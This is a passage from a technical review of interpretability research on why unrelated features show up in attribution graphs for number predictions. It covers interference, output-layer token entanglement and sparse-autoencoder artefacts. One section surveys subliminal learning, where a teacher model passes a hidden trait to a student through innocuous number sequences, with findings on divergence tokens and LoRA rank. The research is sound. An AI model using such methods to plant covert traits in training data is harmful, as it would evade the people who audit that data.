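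Interference could also make an unrelated feature look like a last-digit feature to someone who saw only the tokens it promotes. If the feature's direction overlapped with the number wave of period 10, it would promote every number with a certain last digit. If it overlapped with a single token instead, the result might look more like the reported link between "owl" and 087.

No study seems to have measured how often features for unrelated subjects change a digit through overlapping directions. The closest work is on how numbers affect other numbers. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read facts such as birth years and populations from two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. A probe trained on the year someone started work predicted birth years better than one trained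 on birth years, so the representations of the two facts share much of the same space.

Takagi and colleagues also put questions and answers about other people or places before each question. The models' answers shifted towards the average of those earlier answers, and the shift was larger with more examples and in smaller models. The internal activity that represented the number shifted too. So irrelevant numbers can disturb an answer, but overlap isn't the only possible cause. The models may have used the examples to estimate the size of the answer, which would be reasonable in most text.

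*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) changed number vectors directly, correcting those of four tokens that its probes had misread. The error rate on additions involving those tokens fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. So a misplaced number vector can cause mistakes, but about three quarters of the errors remained, and the experiment didn't test whether unrelated features contributed to them.

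### Is interference noise?

Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as real connections that are "essentially noise". These weights affect what the network does but don't reduce its loss, and training would largely remove them if the network had enough dimensions. On this view, anyone studying what a model has learned should filter them out. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore them too, or at least treat them as much less important than useful weights, but say they aren't fully convinced.

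Some experiments suggest that networks work better with less interference. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the connections in a toy model with 128 features and removed the lowest-ranked ones. With the best ranking, the reduced network had a lower loss than the complete one. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spread a fixed number of weights over more neurons, which reduced interference and improved performance. The extra neurons may have helped in other ways too, so the toy model is clearer evidence.

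Prieto and colleagues object that overlap can be useful. In their networks, the word "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct on its own, but related words in the same passage pushed its reconstruction in the right direction. This context improved the result in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. Prieto and colleagues call this effect constructive interference. Turner and colleagues would call it a useful connection, because they count only irrelevant or harmful connections as interference. Much of this disagreement is about how to define interference, but in practice it means that a researcher can't conclude that a connection is noise just because the two directions overlap.

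The results in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) are harder to explain on the noise view. Newgas trained networks to compute, for every pair of 100 inputs, whether both were active, which is the same kind of job a lookup feature does for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9". Every neuron contributed to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own.

Each neuron in these networks gives every input either a small positive weight or a larger negative one, such as 0.1 or −0.25. For a given pair, the output adds the neurons that give both inputs the same kind of weight and subtracts those that give them different kinds. The terms cancel unless both inputs are active. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. An attribution list for "6 and 9" would include every active neuron, and each would contribute to the output without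 having any special connection to 6 or 9. It isn't known whether language models add this way. Newgas also studied neurons, and a dictionary might separate these into clearer features.

Even harmful interference can be important for explaining a model's behaviour. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* argues that attackers can exploit it with inputs that activate features in combinations ordinary data never produces. A prompt that mixes scripture with decimals could accidentally have a similar effect.

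Whether to filter out an accidental overlap depends on what a researcher is trying to explain. If a "religious texts" feature pushed "85" above "95" through such an overlap, it helped cause the wrong answer, and an explanation of that answer would be incomplete without it. But the push would be poor evidence that the model had learned a connection between scripture and 85.

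## Are number tokens tied to unrelated words in the output layer?

Overlapping directions could also tie one token to another. The best-known claim of this kind is that some language models link the word "owl" to the number 087, so that whatever promotes one also promotes the other. If many numbers are linked to unrelated words in this way, a feature that promotes one of those words would also promote the linked number and could appear on that number's attribution list.

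### The softmax bottleneck

Llama 3 8B computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from a final vector of 4,096 dimensions. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. The model can set at most 4,096 of those differences independently, and these determine the rest. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

In a model with two dimensions and three tokens, the output vectors might be (1, 0) for "owl", (0, 1) for "cat" and (0.5, 0.5) for "087". Each logit is the dot product of the final vector and the token's output vector, so a final vector of (x, y) gives logits of x for "owl", y for "cat" and (x + y)/2 for "087". The logit of "087" is always the average of the other two, so "087" can never be the single most likely token.

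| Final vector | "owl" | "cat" | "087" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (2, 0) | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| (4, 0) | 87% | 2% | 12% |

Promoting "owl" raises the logit of "087" from 0 to 2, but the probability of "087" falls because "owl" gains more. The tie between "owl" and "087" is visible only when "087" is compared with "cat". "087" and "cat" start out equally likely, and "087" ends up 7.4 times as likely as "cat".

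This example depends on the three output vectors lying on one line. If the vector for "087" were (0.5, 0.6), the model could produce any split of probabilities. It would give "087" 99% with a final vector of (50, 50), but only 45% with (5, 5). So a model can sometimes separate two tokens whose output vectors overlap, though it may need a much longer final vector.

A model with 128,000 tokens and a 4,096-dimensional hidden state can't set every logit independently, so some must be tied, but this limit doesn't determine which ones. Chance overlaps between token vectors in 4,096 dimensions are small, so a strong tie between "owl" and one particular number would need another cause.

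### Owls in number sequences

The claim about 087 came out of research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on those sequences. The second copy became much more likely to prefer owls, although its training data never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a trait to another copy of that model but not to Qwen2.5.

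Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that entangled tokens help explain this. On their account, a teacher that loves owls gives "owl" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of 087, so 087 appears more often in the sequences. The student learns to write 087 more often, and this raises the probability of "owl".

To find such pairs, they told a model to love owls, asked for its favourite animal and looked for the most probable number at the point where the model would answer "owl". They then reversed the test by telling the model to love the number 087 and asking for its favourite animal. "Owl", which previously had a probability of 1%, became one of the five most likely tokens. The prompt "You love the number 23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%.

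These results are for Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, which is puzzling because Qwen models should split 087 into three tokens. The pair may have come from a model with three-digit tokens, such as Llama.

Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, and subliminal learning worked for 7 of the 18. Zur and colleagues take the overlap between the two lists as a sign of a common cause, and name three animals for which both worked and three for which both failed. These examples are weak evidence, because at these success rates two unrelated effects would both work for about five animals and both fail for about four.

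The training data provides better evidence. Zur and colleagues analysed the number sequences from the original experiments and found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's data than in the data for other animals. They also generated owl data with GPT-4.1 nano while excluding every token with a probability below 5%. Subliminal learning succeeded about 28% of the time with this data, instead of 60%. Rare tokens therefore seem to contribute to the effect, although much of it remained without them.

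Even if words and unrelated numbers share directions in the output layer, that sharing may not cause subliminal learning.

### Do words and numbers share output directions?

One reader of the owl post objected that it never tested the first claim directly. The simplest test would be to measure the cosine similarity between the output vectors for "owl" and "087" and compare it with the similarity between "owl" and other numbers. Prompting with "087" is a much less direct test, because the number passes through every layer before the model names an animal, and any of those layers could create the link.

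*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) has since made that measurement in Llama 3.1, using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. For each animal, it correlates the similarity between the animal's and the number's output vectors with how likely the model is to name the animal after being told to love the number. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model.

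The link is weak. A correlation of 0.188 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between numbers, and 0.108 for about 1%. Part of the correlation is also not specific to the animal. After Velmurugan subtracted the correlation obtained with the other animals' output vectors, 0.155 remained in the smaller model and 0.046 in the larger one.

Velmurugan also copied the vector at the answer position from a run with one number into a run with another. Swapping it halfway through the 70B model made the final scores for the animals mostly follow the number from the first run (a coefficient of 0.77, where 1 would be complete control). In the 8B model, the same swap had almost no effect halfway through (0.04) and a moderate one three quarters of the way through (0.59). By the depths where the swap worked, earlier layers had turned the number into a preference among animals. Overlap in the output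 layer might add to that preference, but it can't account for how the number's influence reached the answer position.

Models that split numbers into digits don't seem to have the same link. In Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, Velmurugan scored all three digits in sequence and checked whether numbers that an animal prompt promoted also promoted the animal. The correlations were −0.050 and −0.048, compared with 0.109 and 0.085 in the two Llama models. The Qwen models are also much smaller than the Llama models, so the tokenizer may not be the reason for the difference.

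Shared directions aren't enough to make number prompts work. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, whose output vectors are nearly identical (correlation 0.979). Telling the model to love a number made 18 of 20 animals more likely in the tuned version, but only 1 of 20 in the base version. One mundane explanation, which Chauhan and Shah also consider, is that a base model doesn't treat "you love" as an instruction.

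The figure of 18 out of 20 probably overstates the effect. For each animal, Chauhan and Shah used the number that most increased its probability, and with enough numbers to choose from, some increase is likely by chance. They also compared each prompt with an empty one, so the word "love" alone could have made animals more likely. In a larger set of 56 animals, they report that 52 had a ratio of new to old probability above 1, but only 41 had an increase in probability. These counts should match, because a ratio above 1 means the probability increased.

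*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), which mainly used Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B, provides stronger evidence about which tokens share directions. The closest neighbours of "owl" were other spellings of the word and related words such as "eagle". The closest neighbours of "seven" were other number words, and 36 of the 40 closest neighbours of one digit were other number tokens. The strong ties are mostly between related tokens, as one would expect if training had placed them.

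Madl then tested whether training on some tokens affects another through these ties. In Pythia-410M, a student learned to put extra probability on the nearest neighbours of a chosen word, while the word itself was excluded from the training. With 40% of the probability on the neighbours, the word's own probability rose from about 0.007% to 13%. When the extra probability went to random tokens of similar frequency instead, the word stayed at or below 0.02%. The typical tie between unrelated tokens therefore seems negligible, though a set of random tokens could still include one with an unusually strong tie.

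An informal study of Llama 3.2 1B, done in one night, also found little sign of a special link. For each of ten animals, it used the logit lens to track the logits of the animal and five supposedly entangled numbers through the layers, with and without a prompt to love the animal. The difference in logits between the two prompts grew with an average slope of 0.18 for the animals but only 0.03 for the numbers.

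The change in a number's logit also depended mostly on the animal in the prompt. For peacocks, the logits of all the most affected numbers rose by about 9, while for octopuses even the most affected one fell slightly. If loving peacocks raises every number's logit by about the same amount, it doesn't favour any particular number. The study's author describes the results as inconclusive, and flat logits in the middle layers don't rule out an effect that appears only at the end.

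Someone else suggested that 087 looks like "OWL" written in digits, as in the slang that replaces letters with similar-looking numbers. In that case, the link would be a learned association, not a result of a shortage of dimensions. This might explain 087, but it doesn't obviously explain the link between 23 and cats.

A feature for number words that promoted a digit would be unsurprising in an attribution list. An owl feature that strongly promoted one number would be harder to explain by overlap in the output layer, at least in the models tested so far.

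### Does the overlap cause subliminal learning?

A reader of the owl post pointed out that in the original experiments, shuffling the numbers made the transfer of the owl preference much weaker. Shuffling keeps every number's frequency the same, so a large part of the signal must depend on where in a sequence the numbers occur rather than on how often entangled numbers appear.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, trace the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher might both continue "192, 437" with "362, 14", but then the first writes a 4 and the second a 7. That last digit is a divergence token, while the digits before it give the student no information about which animal the teacher loves.

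"Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning" concludes that subliminal learning doesn't need token entanglement, or the gradual leaking of small probabilities through thousands of samples. Leaving divergence tokens out of the training removed most of the transfer. Early layers matter most, and fine-tuning a single early layer can be enough. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence against a signal that depends on rare tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token. A number that was slightly more likely than usual would never appear in such data unless it was the most probable choice. For eagles, however, more random sampling worked better.

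Nief and colleagues mainly studied how the student's training affects the transfer. Most of their students used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can change in each weight matrix. With 10,000 number sequences per dataset, the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

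That conclusion hasn't held up. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a higher one. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student of the same Qwen model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, versus 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

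Other results from Nief and colleagues are more relevant to the output layer. After training on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one. Switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching it on everywhere except that word largely removed the effect.

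The output vectors are the same under every system prompt, and this kind of training doesn't change them. The preference the student learned must therefore be in the layers, where it mostly affects how the model processes a familiar piece of the prompt. Overlap between the output vectors could still have shaped what the student learned.

In the Llama 3.1 model family, Velmurugan found a small link between output vectors and animal preferences, but Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning. Sharing output directions is evidently not enough to produce subliminal learning, at least with the training methods Nief and colleagues used.

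The need for a common base model is harder to interpret. It counts against explanations based on what any model could learn from the internet, such as 087 looking like "OWL", because a student with a different base model should then pick up the preference too. Accidental overlaps fit the finding better because they would differ between separately trained models, as interference weights do in toy networks trained from different seeds. But almost anything else that varies between training runs would also fit. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models, so the requirement isn't absolute.

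Some evidence still suggests that overlap plays a role. Velmurugan compared output-vector similarity with published results on how strongly 16 animal preferences transferred to student models, and found a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and each animal had only one training run. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied a preference for certain answer letters in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out divergence tokens cut the transferred bias to a quarter, but the overlap between tokens predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

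Madl trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher model that favoured one digit, leaving that digit out of the training signal. The student's probability of producing the digit on unrelated prompts still rose from 0.015% to 1.7%. It fell to zero when Madl removed the overlap between the digit's output vector and those of its neighbours, while removing random directions had no such effect. But the experiment links one number to other numbers, not to unrelated words, and the effect was small. Madl also accepts that divergence tokens may account for most of the transfer in the usual experiments.

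The two explanations are compatible because overlap could be one reason teachers diverge. For example, a teacher that loves owls might start with a logit of 5.0 for "7" and 4.9 for "4". If loving owls adds 0.2 to the logit for "4" through a shared output direction, the teacher writes "4", while a teacher that loves cats still writes "7". Leaving that token out of the training would weaken the transfer whether the extra 0.2 came from the output layer or an earlier one. To distinguish between these sources, researchers could remove the overlap between "owl" and the digits from the teacher's output vectors and count how many divergence tokens remain.

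## How much of the problem comes from the feature dictionary?

Overlapping directions are a property of the model, but most features on an attribution list come from a dictionary that researchers trained afterwards. If the dictionary divides the model's activity in an odd way, an unrelated feature can appear to influence a number even though no unit in the model matches that feature. This could explain many puzzling dictionary features, but not the Bible neurons in Llama, because neurons are part of the model itself.

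### What the training rewards

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, gives each feature an activation (mostly zero) and rebuilds the vector from the features' directions:

rebuilt x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant vector. Training usually tries to minimise

loss = (distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ × sparsity penalty

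The penalty grows as more features are active or as their activations get larger, and λ sets its weight in the loss. Some dictionaries instead use a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the highest positive scores active and sets the rest to zero. Transcoders have a similar loss, but they are trained to match an MLP's output.

Neither part of the loss rewards the dictionary for finding the units that the model computes with. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a dictionary with no error on its training text could still have learned different mechanisms from the model's, and might then fail on unusual text.

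The reconstruction error is considerable. Haiku's largest dictionary has a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the largest dictionary for Anthropic's 18-layer research model. If these percentages are shares of squared length, the part missing from Haiku's MLP outputs is √0.217, or about 0.47, times as long as the outputs.

An attribution graph puts what the feature dictionary misses into error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where their content came from. In the graph for one scrambled request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

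Suppose a model adds the Roman numerals XXXVI and LIX. If such sums are rare in the training text, the dictionary may have no feature for the crucial step. An error node would then represent that step, and features for Roman emperors or psalm numbers could rank highest among the labelled features.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting means that a dictionary has several narrow features where a researcher expected a single general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger dictionaries had even narrower features.

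Numbers could split in the same way. For example, a dictionary might have four features that promote "95", one each for sums, percentages, years and psalm numbers. If "36+59=" slightly resembles a verse reference, the psalm feature may also activate. An attribution list would then include psalms as a cause of "95", although the model may have only one direction for that number.

Absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one in certain cases. A general feature for U.S. cities, for example, can become a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

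The sparsity penalty encourages the dictionary to combine features that often occur together. Suppose the model represents the 5 in a verse number with two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "verse" and one for "ends in 5". If the penalty is the sum of the activations, using a separate feature for each direction gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between them needs an activation of only √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. If verse numbers ending in 5 are common enough, the dictionary may get a combined feature for them. If an addition problem happened to activate this "Bible verses" feature, the feature could represent the last digit while the ordinary "ends in 5" feature stayed inactive.

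In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found no evidence of absorption in dictionaries they trained on MLPs, but they note that the available test was designed mainly for residual stream dictionaries.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

Paulo and Belrose also trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting values. Two dictionaries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others.

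Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. The type of dictionary also mattered. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, but Paulo and Belrose attribute such results partly to smaller dictionaries and a different activation rule.

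Features without a counterpart in the other dictionary can still have convincing labels. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well, but its closest match there responded to fragments of words. Both dictionaries had a feature for percent signs, but the similarity between the two features' directions was only 0.75, where identical directions score 1.

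A feature that doesn't reappear may still describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. That rate is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and only the features' output directions had to match.

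Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of the dictionaries, were active less often than stable ones and responded more often to word fragments and punctuation. Removing them hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Yet as a group, they covered much the same part of the model's activity in every dictionary. The dictionaries seem to represent the same activity with different sets of directions.

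If a second dictionary has no "religious texts" feature, the feature is probably not a unit of the model, but the activity it describes may be real. Its effect on most text is likely to be small, though that is weak evidence about its effect on a particular sum.

### Cutting up a circle

Splitting is almost unavoidable when a model stores a quantity on a curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and examined how they can "tile" the circle with many features, each covering a short stretch. Haiku's dictionary similarly divides the curve for character counts into ten features.

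The circle for last digits shows how this could mislead someone. In an invented example, a dictionary has features for "ends in 4" and "ends in 6" but none for "ends in 5". The direction for 5 lies halfway between the other two, 36 degrees from each, so the dictionary can rebuild it exactly by giving both features an activation of 0.62. If each feature promotes digits according to how close they are on the circle, the pushes are:

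| Last digit | From "ends in 4" | From "ends in 6" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The features' combined effect correctly favours 5, but a list of causes for "95" would contain a feature for 4 and a feature for 6. Ablating "ends in 4" would leave 6 as the most strongly promoted digit. The model represents the digit only as a point on a circle, but this result would look like good evidence that it has a separate unit for 4.

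Ameisen and colleagues warn about this kind of artefact in Haiku's less important, roughly periodic features. They don't apply the warning to the main features in the graph for 36+59, several of which they tested by intervention.

The dictionary's training text matters too. *Successor Heads* (2023) trained a dictionary mostly on the numbers from 0 to 500 to find features for last digits, then had to check separately whether those features also worked for days and months. A dictionary trained on web text is much less likely to learn such clean features for numbers.

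A random-noise control can help distinguish real waves from artificial ones. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studied features for curved lines in an image model, replacing everything except the basic circle with noise of equal strength and passing the result through the same dictionary. The comparison showed that the extra waves came from the model, not from the dictionary or the noise. A similar test on Haiku's periodic number features would directly address Ameisen and colleagues' concern.

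### "Pros and cons" behind an even number

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives a real example of a dictionary feature that looks unrelated to the number it influences. The company trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small and built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a later year.

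The most influential features mostly promoted larger numbers, as expected. But the feature that ranked 6th of 146 for the answer "20" was most active on words such as the "and" in "pros and cons" and the "or" in "right or wrong". When the starting year was odd, this feature promoted even numbers and suppressed odd ones.

Goodfire suggests that the feature represents opposites in general, with odd and even as one example. If so, a label such as "contrasting phrases" would be accurate but incomplete. The dictionary could also have merged two unrelated directions into one feature. An earlier study of neurons in the same model found no clear equivalent of the feature, which is slight evidence that it is an artefact of the dictionary. However, that study combined many prompts, while Goodfire chose its features from just one. Goodfire reports how strongly the feature directly promotes each number,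 but not what happens when the feature is ablated.

Other features in the graph also fit the task poorly. One, ranked 14th of 137, promoted years below about 27 and suppressed later years. For several features, the text that activated them most suggested a different role than their effect on the logits did.

### How closely attribution graphs follow the model

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the prompts, which excluded very easy ones. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by including error nodes, but those nodes then make up part of the explanation.

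Two scores measure how much of a graph the feature dictionary explains. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. A representative graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone" scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because gaps compound along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of the influence after two steps and 51% after three.

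Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether a graph predicts how features affect each other. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, so the graphs ranked the effects fairly well by size. The test ignored whether an effect was positive or negative. They don't name the model they tested, but it was probably the 18-layer one. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable accuracy in a related test on an image generator.

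The graph's predictions get worse over more layers. One layer after a change, the graph's version of the model and the real model had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the directions became less similar and the sizes of the changes could differ enormously, especially with larger dictionaries. For a sum, a graph is therefore more reliable about a late feature for "95" than about an early "religious texts" feature whose influence passes through many layers.

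Simplifying a graph makes it even less accurate. In an earlier approach that Shi and colleagues review, the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

### Features near the cutoff

A small change can also switch a dictionary feature on or off. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied how often this happens in TopK dictionaries, where the cutoff is the score of the weakest feature that stays active. A feature's margin is how far its score would have to move to change whether it is active, if all other scores stayed the same. When the scores around the cutoff are positive,

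margin of an active feature = its score − the highest inactive score

margin of an inactive feature = its score − the cutoff

In an invented example, a dictionary keeps two features active, and a researcher ablates a feature in the layer before:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ends in 5" | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| "near 92" | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
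| "religious texts" | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

"Religious texts" had a margin of −0.1. Its score didn't change, but it became active because the score of "near 92" fell below it. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection of active features, so it would predict an activation of 2.7 for "near 92" and 0 for "religious texts". Its error is 0.95 times the size of the true change, barely better than predicting no change, for which the ratio is 1.

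Li proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then selects the top k again. In the example, it would predict every activation correctly.

Li compared the two graphs on dictionaries for neighbouring layers of two very small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li zeroed each active feature in the earlier layer and compared the predicted activations in the next layer with the real ones. The table gives the median error. ReLU dictionaries, unlike TopK ones, keep every feature with a positive score.

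| Dictionaries | Selection changed | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK, trained by Li | 92% | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

In the public TopK dictionaries, features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change. In the ReLU dictionary, they accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU feature's activation rises gradually from zero instead of jumping to the cutoff. Gentler interventions caused fewer switches. When Li reduced a feature's activation by 10%, the set of selected features changed in 19 to 25% of cases in the public TopK dictionaries.

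The margin graph was better than the standard graph at predicting the dictionary's activations but worse at predicting the model's behaviour. Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard one. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

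This is because the dictionary's description of the model changed more than the model did. At the median, the features that switched on or off implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the model's activity. A change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed.

A feature that barely enters a graph may therefore be there only because it ranked just above another feature. A slightly different prompt could remove it from the graph while leaving the model's activity nearly unchanged. Features at the cutoff are also weak. In the public TopK dictionaries, their activations are only 6 to 15% of the strongest feature's. Weak activations often occur in mixed contexts, so these features are especially likely to have labels that seem unrelated.

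Margins also help explain why graphs from different dictionaries differ. Li rewrote the features of one dictionary as combinations of features from another trained from a different seed. These combinations reproduced 85% of the first dictionary's graph when they could use all of the second dictionary's features, but only 47% when limited to its active ones. Much of the missing content was in features that had narrowly missed the cutoff for becoming active. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random 10%.

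None of Li's experiments involved arithmetic. Haiku's transcoder gives each feature its own threshold instead of keeping only the k most active features, so features don't displace one another in the same way. Their activations still jump at the threshold, so similar effects are plausible, but Li didn't measure them. For a single sum, a researcher can avoid the problem by rerunning the model and checking which features are active. On the graphics processor Li used, this was faster than building a margin graph.

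### Reading a feature's role from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) suggests another method, which compares a feature's weights with the model's and uses no example text. The feature's input weights show which tokens tend to activate it, and its output direction shows which tokens it promotes. The output direction also shows how the feature affects attention in the next layer, either by changing what a token attends to or by making that token attract more attention.

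Liu and Deng counted a feature as linked to tokens if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. Judged by the tokens they promote, about a quarter of the features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B met these criteria on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did in the early layers, but over half did in the last layer. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection.

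They then ablated features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the logit of each feature's top token. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, a token-linked feature had a larger effect than a similar feature without such a link. Features that the weights linked to attention also had much larger effects on attention than matched controls did.

A "religious texts" feature might therefore influence a sum without promoting any number, for example by making a head attend to "36" instead of "59". Standard attribution graphs would leave out that effect because they hold attention patterns fixed. But a feature for sums from 88 to 96 could fail the token test because it spreads its effect over nine numbers. Liu and Deng also ablated each feature on the text that activated it most, so their results may not apply to a feature that is only weakly active on an "=" sign.

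### Graphs as hypotheses

Researchers use attribution graphs as hypotheses to test on the real model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an example in which Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a Texas feature appeared to lead to the answer "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with one for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

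No one seems to have published a figure for how often such tests succeed. Ameisen and colleagues say they could typically confirm the effects they expected in their case studies, with some deviations. But they usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, which makes a direct connection between two features almost certain to pass, so the meaningful test is of the effects further along the path.

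Liu and Deng's rate of 88 to 100% is higher than we should expect for a typical graph, because they chose features with a clear predicted effect and tested only that effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and revise their hypotheses along the way. It also cites evidence that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, and that patching a direction can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

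A feature can pass an ablation test and still be an artefact of the dictionary. In the circle example, ablating "ends in 4" would change the last digit even though the model has no separate feature for 4.

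## How can one tell which explanation is right?

Ablating the "religious texts" feature on one sum shows whether it affects that sum, but not why. Telling the five explanations apart takes several tests, and the easiest should come first because their results show which of the others are worth running.

### Six tests

The first test is exact ablation, in which the researcher removes each of the top 20 or so features in turn and reruns the model each time. If removing a high-scoring feature barely changes the output, even when features with similar roles are removed too, the likely explanation is scoring error, or a dictionary artefact if the score came from an attribution graph.

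Removing any strongly active feature tends to disturb a model, so if the output does change, the effect should be compared with that of removing a control feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that each respond to a single word or number, in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they picked a random control from the same dictionary with between half and twice the feature's average activation. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one dictionary, removing the features lowered the logits of their tokens significantly more than removing the controls did.

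Matching control features on activation probably isn't enough for numbers. In the same study, removing features for numbers and digits lowered their tokens' logits by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for features for ordinary nouns. If most of the controls are noun features, any number-related feature may look special. Controls drawn from the features active on the same "=" sign would be better.

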